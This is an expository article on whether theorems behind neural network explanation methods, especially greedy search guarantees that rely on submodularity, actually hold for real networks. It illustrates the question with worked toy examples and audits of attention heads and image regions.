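# Do the Guarantees Given for Neural Network Explanations Rest on Assumptions the Networks Violate?

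## What a guarantee for an explanation says and how it can fail

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A large network has billions of weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network turns an input such as a chest X-ray into an output such as a probability of disease. Anyone with the weights can compute that output exactly, but no doctor can tell from the weights what in the X-ray produced it.

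An explanation method takes a trained network, and usually one input, and returns an account of what drives the output. Many come with a guarantee, meaning a theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, the explanation has this property". *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Robinette, Oguz and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need explanations with formal guarantees when they rely on networks for tasks where mistakes are dangerous, such as driving or medical diagnosis. It objects that two popular methods, LIME and integrated gradients, highlight influential parts of the input but offer no guarantee about decision boundaries, the places where a change in the input flips the network's answer. Integrated gradients does have theorems behind it, but they concern other properties.

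### Features, baselines and set functions

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature one number for its contribution to the output. A feature may be a region of pixels, a word, or a column in a table of patient data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, define an attribution as a list of numbers (a1, ..., an), where ai is the contribution of feature i at the input x relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of the features. They use one because people also assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause.

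A network built for images of 100 by 100 pixels needs a value for all 10,000 pixels, so a researcher who wants to see what it does without a feature has to put something in that feature's place. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing features and compared the substitutes they use. Some methods set the removed features to zero or to a default such as grey pixels. Others average the network's output over values drawn from real data, and only some of these choose the values based on the features that remain. A few blur the image, which Covert and colleagues do not count as full removal because a large object such as a mountain is still visible after blurring.

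The right substitute depends on the data. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used all zeros for pictures of handwritten digits, since zero is the background colour. For DNA sequences they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. They advise asking what one wants to measure differences against.

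With a baseline fixed, a researcher can keep any subset of the features, replace the rest and record the network's response. The rule that gives a number to every such subset is a set function. Writing S for the features kept,

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ everywhere else).

Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues compare use the loss as the response instead of the prediction. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is, either for one input or averaged over a dataset. A set function on d features has 2^d values, which is over a million for 20 features, so an explanation has to condense them. An attribution condenses them to one number per feature, while a selection method returns a small subset of features, such as the ten image regions that come closest to preserving the original prediction.

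The same construction works inside the network, with internal components in place of input features. Removing a component then means deleting or overwriting its output, which researchers call ablation. A circuit is a subset of components that they consider responsible for a given behaviour.

Changing the baseline can change the whole set function even when the network and the input stay the same. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, f = x1 · x2, at the input (1, 1). Under the baseline (0, 0), keeping either feature alone gives 0. Under the baseline (1, 0), keeping feature 2 alone gives 1, the full output, because the baseline already sets feature 1 to 1. Both baselines are valid, but they set up different comparisons. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution method makes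 assumptions, and that an attribution is meaningful only relative to those assumptions.

### A valid proof about other coins

A cashier giving change usually takes the largest coin that fits, then the largest that fits what is left, until nothing is left. With US coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, this method always uses the fewest possible coins. Van Cott and Zhang (2023), in *The change-making problem for six coin values and beyond*, derive this result, and the same result for euro coins, from earlier theorems. They then suppose that the United States replaced its 10 and 25 cent coins with 15 and 20 cent coins. To give 30 cents, the cashier would now use three coins (20 + 5 + 5) when two (15 + 15) would be enough. The proof for the old coins is still correct, but it doesn't cover the new set.

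The cashier can still be right when the assumption fails. For 35 cents the habit gives 20 + 15, which is the fewest coins possible. But the guarantee no longer holds, so a customer who wants to know whether the change is minimal must check each amount separately. A theorem can also stop applying without any change in the currency. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of every coin, and a drawer that has run out of 5 cent pieces is in effect a different coin system. With that drawer, the habit gives 30 cents as a quarter and five pennies, which is six coins, when three dimes would do.

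Anyone can show that the cashier is wrong by trying other combinations, but this kind of check is rarely possible for explanations of networks. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten regions from an image cut into a hundred, and nobody can run the network on all of them to see whether the ten that a method returned were the best. Because users can't make this comparison, they rely on the theorem, and they may not notice when one of its assumptions fails.

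### Four questions about a guarantee

Whether a guarantee supports the explanation in hand depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What object is the theorem about: the network, an altered copy of it, or a proxy score?
2. Are its assumptions true of that object, and can anyone check them?
3. Is the bound tight enough to rule anything out?
4. Does the conclusion bear on what the user needs to know?

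Theorems are often about something close to the network rather than the network itself. Two of the methods that Covert and colleagues describe train a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first when features are missing. Another trains a separate model for every subset of features. A user can apply a theorem about these models to the original network only as far as the models match it.

A guarantee can also fail to apply because the theorem covers a different score from the one the search uses. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched Pythia-410M, a small language model, for the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) behind one narrow behaviour. They varied how often two symbols occurred in a prompt and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between two answer words,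 a shift they call the count effect. Their search adds heads one at a time to raise a normalised score, which penalises a set of heads for overshooting the effect it is supposed to reproduce. Their theorem about such searches concerns a score without this penalty and assumes that adding a head never lowers that score. In audits, they found additions that lowered the normalised score, so the proof does not carry over directly, and they state that the theorem does not guarantee the result of their search. The heads they found may still be good ones. Ablating sets of 1 to 12 of them removed between 65.5 and 91.6 per cent of the count effect, a measurement that does not depend on the theorem.

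Some assumptions take much more work to check than others. Integrated gradients needs a network that is differentiable almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that networks built from the usual parts meet this condition, so it can be checked by looking at the network's design. The cashier's assumption takes a little more work to check. If the cashier's habit fails for a coin system, the smallest amount for which it fails is above the third-smallest coin and below the sum of the two largest. For coins of 1, 5, 15 and 20 cents, that leaves 19 amounts to check, from 16 to 34 cents.

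Claims about every subset of a network's components take far more work to check. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a 2026 study of what finite experiments can certify about a network, examines how many interventions are needed to support two claims about the attention heads of language models. A researcher can show that at most k heads are needed for a behaviour by finding one set of k heads that works, but showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the heads of a model individually took about a thousand interventions, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. The largest model had 576 heads, which form 165,600 pairs and more than 31 million triples. An assumption about all subsets therefore quickly becomes impractical to verify in full, though a single counterexample can still refute it.

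A theorem can apply and still give a bound too loose to be useful. Li and colleagues also prove that the score predicted from the attributions of individual heads lies within ε/|Δ| of the score measured by intervening on them together. Here Δ is the count effect, and ε limits the error from interactions the attributions leave out. A score of 1 means that the heads account for the effect perfectly, and 0 means no improvement over leaving the network alone. In their main experiment, Δ was 3.184 when the symbols came in random order but only 0.239 when all copies of one symbol came first. If ε were 0.2 in both cases, a predicted score of 0.9 would put the measured score between about 0.84 and 0.96 for the random order. For the sorted order, the same prediction would allow anything from about 0.06 up to the maximum of 1, so the bound would be nearly vacuous, meaning that it rules out almost no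 scores.

Even an exact result can fail to answer the user's question. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its network uses a watermark on the X-ray to predict disease. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that its attributions add up to the network's output minus its output at the baseline. The theorem is about the network itself, its assumptions hold, and its conclusion is an equality. Yet *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for methods of this kind, a zero attribution does not in general mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. The watermark could get a zero attribution, and the attributions could add up correctly, even though the network reacts to watermarks. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first. Running the network many times on suitably changed inputs may then answer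 the question more directly.

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases from the nuclear industry to the safety policies of leading AI developers. In a safety case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for a precise claim, evidence, and an argument linking the two. This raises the standard for a guarantee, because a theorem cannot supply that link if nobody has checked its assumptions on the deployed network.

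### A network with four inputs

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the difficulties concrete. It has four input features, each 0 or 1, and its output is

G = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 2 ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is one of the most common non-linear functions in neural networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−1) = 0. All four features are 1 in the input to be explained and 0 in the baseline.

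Features 1 and 2 are redundant. When both are 0, the first ReLU equals 1 and cancels the leading 1 in the formula. When one or both are 1, the ReLU equals 0 and the leading 1 remains. This half of G is Shrikumar and colleagues' example of saturation. With both features at 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to 0 lowers it. Sundararajan and colleagues use a version with a single input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat.

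Features 3 and 4 affect the output only when both are present. The second ReLU then equals 1, which the formula doubles, and otherwise it equals 0. A network that flags complaints in customer reviews might combine words in these two ways. Either "terrible" or "awful" would be enough to signal a complaint, while "not" and "good" would signal one only together.

Keeping a feature means leaving it at 1, and removing it means setting it to 0. The set function therefore has 16 values:

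| Kept from features 1 and 2 | Neither 3 nor 4 | Only 3 | Only 4 | Both 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Only 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output is 3 with every feature kept and 0 at the baseline. The formula also accepts fractions, such as x1 = 0.5, which methods like integrated gradients use as they move gradually from the baseline to the input. Any claim about subsets depends only on these 16 numbers, so a reader can check an assumption against all of them in a few minutes.

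An element's marginal gain is the change in a set function when that element joins a given subset. No marginal gain in the table is negative, so G is monotone. In one half of the network, feature 2 raises G by 1 when it joins the empty set and by 0 when feature 1 is already present, which is a case of diminishing returns, or submodularity. Feature 4, in the other half, adds 0 when it joins the empty set but 2 when feature 3 is already present.

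## The greedy search guarantee and its need for diminishing returns

Because feature 4's gain grows, the best-known theorem about choosing features does not apply to G. The theorem concerns greedy search, which starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the element with the largest marginal gain. To choose ten regions out of a hundred, greedy search needs 955 evaluations of the network, whereas checking every set of ten would need 17 trillion. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that for a monotone submodular set function, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best value that any subset of the same size can reach. Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues note in *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (2017) that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share for all such functions.

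### The theorem and its proof

Let v be the set function, and let v(e | S) be the marginal gain from adding element e to S. Let S* be the best subset of k elements, and let Sᵢ be the subset after i greedy picks. The theorem assumes that v is monotone, submodular, and 0 for the empty set. The proof tracks how the shortfall, v(S*) − v(Sᵢ), changes with each pick.

1. Merging the greedy picks into the best subset cannot lower its value, so v(S*) ≤ v(S* ∪ Sᵢ). This step uses monotonicity.
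2. Now start from Sᵢ and add the missing members of S* one at a time. By submodularity, each of them adds at most what it would add to Sᵢ on its own. The total rise, v(S* ∪ Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ), is therefore at most the sum of v(e | Sᵢ) over the missing members.
3. Greedy search takes the element with the largest gain, so no term in that sum exceeds the gain of its next pick. The sum has at most k terms, and monotonicity keeps the next gain from being negative, so the shortfall is at most k times the next gain.
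4. The next pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the shortfall and leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of it. The shortfall starts at v(S*), because v is 0 for the empty set. After k picks at most (1 − 1/k)^k · v(S*) remains, and (1 − 1/k)^k is below 1/e for every k.

For small subsets the guarantee is higher than 63 per cent, at 75 per cent for two picks and 65 per cent for ten. If the network's response to the baseline is not zero, one subtracts it first, and the theorem then applies to the improvement over the baseline. The theorem bounds the value of the chosen subset but does not guarantee that its members match those of the best subset. When an image contains two equally informative regions, greedy search may return one while the best subset contains the other.

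Step 2 fails on the network G. With two picks allowed, greedy search first compares the four features individually. Features 1 and 2 each add 1, while 3 and 4 add nothing, so it picks feature 1 (or 2). No second feature then adds anything, and the search ends with a value of 1. The best pair is features 3 and 4, with a value of 2. Greedy search therefore reaches 50 per cent of the best value, whereas the theorem would have guaranteed at least 75 per cent.

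G is monotone, so it violates only the submodularity assumption, but without submodularity the greedy result can fall arbitrarily far below the best one. If the weight 2 in the formula for G were 100, features 3 and 4 would still add nothing on their own, so greedy search would still return a pair with value 1, while the best pair would have value 100. In the review example, the search would report "terrible" and miss "not good", however strongly the network reacted to the phrase.

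### When returns diminish only roughly

Greedy search can keep part of its guarantee when a function is only slightly non-submodular. In 2011, in work on choosing variables for linear regression, Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced the submodularity ratio γ, which measures how close a function is to being submodular. For any subset L and group of further elements, one can add up the gains from adding each element to L separately, then divide by the gain from adding them all at once. The ratio γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all choices of L and the group, up to the subset size in question. Under diminishing returns, the separate gains add up to at least the joint gain, so the fraction is never below 1.

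The ratio changes step 2 of the proof. The joint gain of the missing members is now at most 1/γ times the sum of their separate gains, so each pick closes γ/k of the shortfall instead of 1/k. The final bound becomes 1 − exp(−γ), still for monotone functions. A ratio of 1 gives the original 63 per cent, a ratio of 0.5 gives 39 per cent, and a ratio of 0.1 gives less than 10 per cent. For G, features 3 and 4 add nothing separately but 2 together, so the ratio and the bound are both 0.

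Few users could compute γ for their network, since it is a minimum over a very large number of subsets. Elenberg and colleagues warn that it is hard to compute and that a single element can change it drastically. In G, for example, γ is 1 for the first three features alone and drops to 0 when feature 4 is added.

Elenberg and colleagues applied the idea to Inception V3, an image classifier that they retrained to recognise five kinds of flower. They cut each image into at most 30 regions and looked for the five regions that gave the highest likelihood of a chosen label. Their algorithm, Streak, processes the regions once, in random order, and keeps a region if its marginal gain exceeds a threshold. Several copies run in parallel with different thresholds, and Streak returns the best result. It ran about ten times faster than LIME and produced explanations of similar quality.

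Streak comes with a theorem too, but a weak one. Its bound on the expected value, as a share of the best, is at most

γ · (3 − exp(−γ/2) − 2√(2 − exp(−γ/2))) / 2.

Even for a perfectly submodular function, with γ = 1, this comes to 1.6 per cent. Elenberg and colleagues attribute the loose bound to their analysis and expect the algorithm to do much better. The number hardly matters for the flower classifier, because the theorem assumes a monotone function with a positive ratio, and they state that the likelihood they maximise is "neither monotone nor submodular in general". Their evidence that the explanations are good is that Streak picked out the flowers in the pictures, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

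### Choosing which explanations to show

The assumptions do hold in one well-known use of greedy search, LIME's procedure for choosing which explanations to show a user. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one prediction at a time, and a user who wants a general picture of a model can read only a few such explanations. The procedure first gives each input feature an importance, based on how much weight the feature has in the explanations of many examples. The coverage of a set of examples is then the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations.

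Suppose that "terrible" has importance 3, "refund" 2 and "late" 1. A review whose explanation contains "terrible" and "refund" has a coverage of 5. A second review, with "terrible" and "late", would cover 4 by itself but adds only 1 after the first, because each feature counts once. Adding a review never lowers the coverage, and the amount it adds can only shrink as other reviews cover its features. Coverage is therefore monotone and submodular by construction, so the 63 per cent guarantee applies to greedy search.

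The guarantee holds for any table of non-negative importances, including a table of random numbers. If LIME's explanations misdescribe the network, the selected examples still cover at least 63 per cent of what the best selection would cover, but that coverage is calculated from the wrong importances. The theorem is sound and useful for choosing what to read, but it is not evidence about the network.

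### An attempt to prove that an image score is submodular

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, tried to carry the guarantee over to the network's own response. They divide an image into regions, 25 for photographs of birds and 98 for faces, and use greedy search to find the regions that best explain a prediction. The search maximises the sum of four terms:

- confidence, which is 1 minus the uncertainty that a specially trained network assigns to the selected regions
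- effectiveness, which adds up, over the selected regions, the distance from each to the most similar other selected region, so that near-duplicates score low
- consistency, which is the similarity between the network's internal representation of the selected regions and a target, such as its representation of the whole image
- collaboration, which is 1 minus that same similarity for the image with the selected regions removed.

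Chen and colleagues state as lemmas that the sum is submodular and monotone, and cite the 1978 theorem to conclude that their search reaches 1 − 1/e of the best score.

Their proof of submodularity assumes that the added region is small, that a first-order (straight-line) approximation describes its effect on the network, and that it helps the explanation. For the confidence term, they argue that a small region's gain is about 0 in any context, so the difference between its gain in a small subset and in a large one is also about 0. For consistency and collaboration, they also treat the gains as small and the difference as about 0. This leaves only one of the four terms, effectiveness, to establish the inequality they need.

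Submodularity depends on the sign of the difference between two gains, so a proof that the difference is roughly 0 does not establish it. The straight-line approximation makes this worse. A region's effect depends on the slope of the network's response, which can differ between a small subset and a large one, and that difference determines whether returns diminish. The gains also cannot all be negligible, because over the whole search they add up to the difference between the full image's score and a blank image's score, and the search uses them to rank the regions. To prove monotonicity, Chen and colleagues treat the confidence gain they had set to 0 as strictly positive, on the grounds that the added region is helpful. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the greedy search guarantee requires monotonicity for every region, including distracting ones. In their opening example,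 a few regions give the correct label a confidence of 0.95 but the whole image gives 0.73, so some of the remaining regions must have lowered it.

The surviving term is not submodular either, as a landscape with five patches shows. Two are identical patches of sky, two are identical patches of grass, and one is on the horizon, with a representation halfway between sky and grass. On the cosine distance that Chen and colleagues use, sky and grass are 1 apart, identical patches are 0 apart, and the horizon is about 0.29 from each of the others. If one patch of sky and one of grass are selected, effectiveness is 1 + 1 = 2. Adding the horizon gives each of the three a neighbour at 0.29, so the total falls to 0.88, a gain of −1.12. If all four patches of sky and grass are selected, effectiveness is 0 because each has an identical neighbour, and adding the horizon raises it to 0.29. The gain is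 therefore larger for the larger subset. The proof wrongly assumes that a new region brings more existing regions closer to a neighbour in a larger subset. Here, the horizon brings two closer in the small subset and none in the large one.

The method works well on the usual benchmarks. The insertion score is the network's average response as the regions are revealed in the chosen order, so a higher score means that the important regions came early. On correctly classified images, Chen and colleagues' method scored an average of 2.5 per cent higher than HSIC-Attribution, a strong earlier method. Their tests of the four weights suggest that effectiveness, the one term the proof relies on, contributed little to this improvement. On the bird photographs, raising the weight of effectiveness from 1 to 100 lowered the insertion score from 0.726 to 0.654, while raising the weight of consistency to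 20 left it slightly higher, at 0.728.

### Why a two-sided score cannot have diminishing returns

The consistency and collaboration terms together form a two-sided score, which adds the response when a subset is kept to the response lost when it is removed. Let V be the set of all regions, V∖S the regions outside S, and G(S) the network's response to S. The two-sided score is

F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V∖S).

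Several methods search for regions that maximise such a score, on the reasoning that good evidence should be both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved that F can be submodular only if it is modular, meaning that each region has the same marginal gain whichever other regions are already selected. Hua Zhang and Xiaochun Cao co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 one.

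The proof begins with an identity. Writing out F for a subset and for its complement gives

F(S) + F(V∖S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V∖S) + G(V∖S) + G(V) − G(S) = 2G(V).

The two scores always add up to the same constant, C = 2G(V), so F(V∖S) = C − F(S).

Next comes an equivalent form of submodularity. A function F has diminishing returns exactly when, for any two subsets A and B,

F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B).

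Let A be a subset S plus one region, and let B be S plus another. The inequality then means that the first region adds at least as much to S as it adds to B.

Suppose that F is submodular, and apply the inequality to the complements of A and B. Their union is the complement of A ∩ B, and their intersection is the complement of A ∪ B, so

F(V∖A) + F(V∖B) ≥ F(V∖(A ∩ B)) + F(V∖(A ∪ B)).

Replacing each term by C minus the score of the original set turns this into

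2C − F(A) − F(B) ≥ 2C − F(A ∩ B) − F(A ∪ B),

which rearranges to F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B). That is the original inequality with its direction reversed. Both can hold only if the two sides are equal for every A and B, and then F is modular.

This follows from the marginal gains. When a region joins S, F gains the rise in G(S) plus the fall in G(V∖S). If the region joins first, the rise is the difference in G between the region alone and the empty set, and the fall is the difference between the full image and the image without the region. If it joins last, these two amounts swap, so its total gain is the same. Diminishing returns would prevent the gain from increasing as S grows, so it would have to stay constant throughout.

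The proof assumes nothing about the network, the image or the baseline, so it holds for any choice of them. It does assume that both sides are weighted equally, and it covers only the two-sided part of a score. The four-term sum in the 2024 paper also includes confidence and effectiveness, and strong diminishing returns in those terms could in principle outweigh the other two. The landscape example shows that effectiveness cannot be relied on to do this.

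### Checking the result by hand

The small network from before, with G(V) = 3, is one of the rare cases where F is modular. Its six possible pairs fall into three kinds:

| Pair kept | G of the pair | G of the other two | F = G + 3 − G of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One from each half, such as 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

On their own, features 1 and 2 each score 1, and features 3 and 4 each score 2. Every value in the table is the sum of two of these weights, and larger subsets add up in the same way. Greedy search on F picks features 3 and 4, the pair it missed on G. The two sides compensate for each other, as feature 3 shows: it adds nothing when added first, but removing it lowers the full network's score by 2.

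This cancellation works because features interact only in pairs. Suppose instead that a network outputs 1 when three features are all present, say the eyes, nose and mouth of a face, and 0 otherwise. F is then 0 for the empty set, 1 for any one feature, 1 for any two and 2 for all three. Adding the mouth raises F by 1 if it is added first, by 0 if it is added second and by 1 if it is added third. The gain falls and then rises again, so F is neither submodular nor modular.

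Greedy search on F can then fail as badly as it did on G. Suppose there are also two weak background features, each of which raises the response by 0.01 regardless of the others, and the search can pick three features. It first picks a part of the face, for a gain of 1. A second part would add 0 to F, while a background feature adds 0.02 (0.01 for each side), so the search takes both background features. The network's response to the selected set is 0.02, compared with 1 for the eyes, nose and mouth.

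Even a perfect search on F may not give users what they want, because they care about G. Gu and colleagues give an extreme case in which n regions are in a row and G counts the neighbouring pairs that a subset splits. A subset and its complement split the same pairs, so F is 0 for every subset and cannot guide the search. If the search happens to add the regions from left to right, G never exceeds 1, although choosing every other region would bring it to n − 1. This happens even though G is submodular. Gu and colleagues therefore also assume that F stays between two straight-line functions of G.

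The proposed replacement for the 1978 theorem also has a problem. PhaseWin is a faster form of greedy search, and the proof that its number of evaluations grows only in proportion to the number of regions assumes that regions fall into blocks, such as the parts of an object. The first region added from a block must bring a large gain in F, with diminishing returns from block to block, and any later region from the same block must bring a smaller gain than any first one. But F is a two-sided score, so each region brings the same gain whether it is added first or last. In a block of two or more regions, each region would need a large gain if added first and a smaller one if added last, which is impossible. Every region would therefore have to be its own block, and the bound on evaluations would then grow with the square of the number of regions, as it does for ordinary greedy search. In tests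 on 5,000 images that the classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled correctly, PhaseWin still used fewer evaluations than greedy search, 872 per image against 1,736, with an insertion score of 0.799 against 0.824.

### A guarantee withdrawn

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) have taken both positions on LIMA, the successor to the 2024 method. The April 2025 version of their paper, *Less is More*, which shares its main title with the earlier one, presented the score as submodular. The revision of October 2026, four months after PhaseWin, assumes neither submodularity nor monotonicity. It describes redundant regions whose gains shrink, complementary regions whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and distracting regions with negative gains. The revision drops the 1 − 1/e bound and the proofs, and Chen and colleagues now justify their greedy search with experiments.

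LIMA keeps the four terms but weights them very differently: 20 for consistency, 5 for collaboration, 0.05 for confidence and 0.01 for effectiveness. Dropping effectiveness barely changed the insertion score on CLIP, from 0.7981 to 0.7986, whereas dropping consistency cut it to 0.6250.

With weights of 20 and 5, the impossibility proof no longer applies as it stands, but the two main terms of LIMA's score can be submodular only if the network's own response is. Define the interaction of two regions in a context as their joint gain minus the sum of their separate gains. Submodularity means that no interaction is positive. Let a be the interaction of two regions in G when they join S, and b their interaction when they join the regions left over. Their interaction in the weighted score is 20a − 5b in the first context and 20b − 5a in the second. If neither is positive, then 4a ≤ b and 4b ≤ a,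 so 16a ≤ a, and a cannot be positive. A single pair with a positive interaction, like "not" and "good", therefore rules out submodularity, and Gu and colleagues report that vision models contain both overlapping and complementary evidence.

Greedy search can still work well without the guarantee. In Gu and colleagues' tests on CLIP ViT-L/14, it had an insertion score of 0.824, compared with 0.676 for the best method that does not search over subsets. They attribute this to how the benchmark works, since the insertion score rewards a response that rises early and greedy search takes the largest immediate rise at every step. This also limits what the comparison can show, because the benchmark measures nearly the same quantity that the search maximises. Nor can any benchmark compare the result with the best subset, as the 1978 theorem would have done.

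## Measured tests of diminishing returns in real networks

Eight components have only 256 subsets, so a researcher can score every subset and compare the one greedy search picks with the best one. Li and colleagues did this for attention heads in Pythia-410M, the small language model in which they traced the count effect.

### All the subsets of eight heads

Their prompts contain 200 symbols, either 50 or 150 of them B and the rest C. They arranged the symbols in four ways: all the Bs first, all the Cs first, alternating, or in random order. For each arrangement, they screened the model's 384 heads down to 48 candidates and took two pools from these, one of the eight highest-ranked and one of eight drawn at random.

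They gave each subset the normalised score that their search maximises, which is the average of two measurements. The first is how much of the count effect disappears when they set the heads' outputs to zero. The second is how closely the effect reappears when they replace those outputs with averages from prompts with the other count. There are 1,024 ways to add one head to a subset from a pool of eight heads, and they counted an addition as harmful if it lowered the score by more than 0.001.

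| Order of symbols | Additions that lowered the score | Lowest submodularity ratio | Largest loss of greedy search | Heads selected in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 31% | −5.8 | 0.021 | 1 |
| Alternating | 28% | −4.9 | 0.027 | 3 |
| Random | 22% | −3.9 | 0.035 | about 7 |
| All Cs first | 17% | −2.6 | 0.043 | 12 |

The score is neither monotone nor close to submodular, and the greedy bound does not hold when the ratio is negative. The sign of these ratios matters more than their size, because the joint gain in the denominator can be tiny. For example, two heads that each lower the score by 0.006 but together raise it by 0.002 have a ratio of −6. Greedy search still came within 0.043 of the best subset's score in all of these pools.

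The arrangements with the most violations had the smallest losses. A likely reason is that the arrangements differ in how many heads share the effect, which the last column shows for a separate run. With all the Bs first, ablating a single head removed 91 per cent of the count effect. Adding further heads gains little and mostly overshoots, so greedy search can hardly choose badly after that first pick. With all the Cs first, ablating twelve heads together removed only 66 per cent, so a bad choice is more likely. Four arrangements are too few to establish this pattern. The pools are also an easy test, because there are only 70 ways to choose four heads from eight, compared with about 70 billion ways to choose twelve from the 48 candidates. Li and colleagues warn that a small loss in a small pool guarantees nothing about the full pool.

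The audit leaves their search without a guarantee but does not refute their theorem, which covers only a raw utility with no penalty for overshooting. Suppose two heads each account for 70 per cent of the count effect and their effects add up. When the second head joins, the raw utility rises from 0.7 to 1.4, while the normalised score, which penalises overshooting, falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Li and colleagues therefore state that the drops they found neither prove nor disprove that the raw utility is monotone.

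The negative ratios are harder to explain by overshooting alone. If every head pushed in the same direction and the raw effects added up, the penalty would only make returns diminish faster, and no ratio could fall below 1. A negative ratio requires heads that push in opposite directions, or raw effects that interact. For example, a set that reproduces 110 per cent of the effect scores 0.9. If one further head adds 50 percentage points and another subtracts 60, including either one alone lowers the score, to 0.4 or 0.5 respectively, but including both raises it to 1, which gives a ratio of −9. Heads that push against the effect would usually lower the raw utility too, so the audit gives some reason to doubt the theorem's assumptions, although it scored only the normalised version.

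### Response curves from two object detectors

For image regions, Gu and colleagues use a test that needs less computation, since it requires only the record of one greedy search. Under diminishing returns, the gains in that record can never grow from one step to the next. The region picked at step 6 would have added at least as much at step 5, when fewer regions were in place, and greedy search picked a region at step 5 that added at least as much as that. A growing gain therefore refutes submodularity. Shrinking gains do not prove it, because a search over 50 regions passes through only 51 of about a quadrillion subsets.

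One test plotted how strongly Grounding DINO and Florence-2, two models that locate objects in images, responded as more regions of the same image were kept. Grounding DINO's response rose quickly and then levelled off, with local violations of diminishing returns along the way. Florence-2's response rose slowly at first and then faster. However, the test is strict only when the curve shows the score that the search maximised. These curves show the response to the regions kept, while the search maximises the two-sided score. Florence-2's growing gains could therefore come partly from the order of the regions, so its curve strongly suggests growing returns in the response but does not quite prove them.

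Evaluation counts for PhaseWin, their faster search, support the same conclusion on many more images. PhaseWin saves evaluations by setting aside regions whose gains look small, which is safer when gains cannot grow later. With 50 regions on the MS COCO photographs, it needed 537 evaluations per image for Grounding DINO, compared with 2,549 for greedy search. For Florence-2, it needed 2,184, compared with 2,548. Gu and colleagues attribute the smaller saving to Florence-2's weaker local submodularity. Greedy search still outperformed RISE, a method that averages over thousands of random masks, on Florence-2, with an insertion score of 0.768 against 0.748. Its lead was larger on Grounding DINO, at 0.520 against 0.441.

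Gu and colleagues also compared greedy search with PhaseWin 27,000 times across three classifiers. Greedy search won by more than 10 points of insertion score (on a scale of 100) in 13.1 per cent of cases, ranging from 7.7 per cent for ResNet-101 to 20.1 per cent for CLIP RN101. They report the 13.1 per cent as the approximate share of images with unstable rankings, meaning that a region's early gain is a poor guide to its later contribution. They did not measure this instability directly, but offer it as an explanation for the gaps and illustrate it with the three most extreme images. In all three, dividing the image more coarsely brought the two searches' results close together. That fits the idea that small fragments matter only in combination. However, PhaseWin takes shortcuts that can make it lose to greedy search even on a perfectly submodular score, so the 13.1 per cent is not an estimate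 of how often returns grow.

### Keeping components and removing them

Most other measurements come from ablation, and their sign is easy to misread. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER sums them. In the four-input network from before, features 3 and 4 form an AND gate and features 1 and 2 an OR gate. With two inputs, the gates respond as follows:

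| Gate | Response with one kept | Response with both kept | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

An AND gate shows growing returns when a researcher adds components and diminishing returns when a researcher removes them, while an OR gate does the reverse. If an ablation study finds that removing components together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each separately, that is therefore evidence against diminishing returns for a search that chooses which components to keep. Chen, Yang and colleagues found both kinds of interaction in the language models they examined. OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

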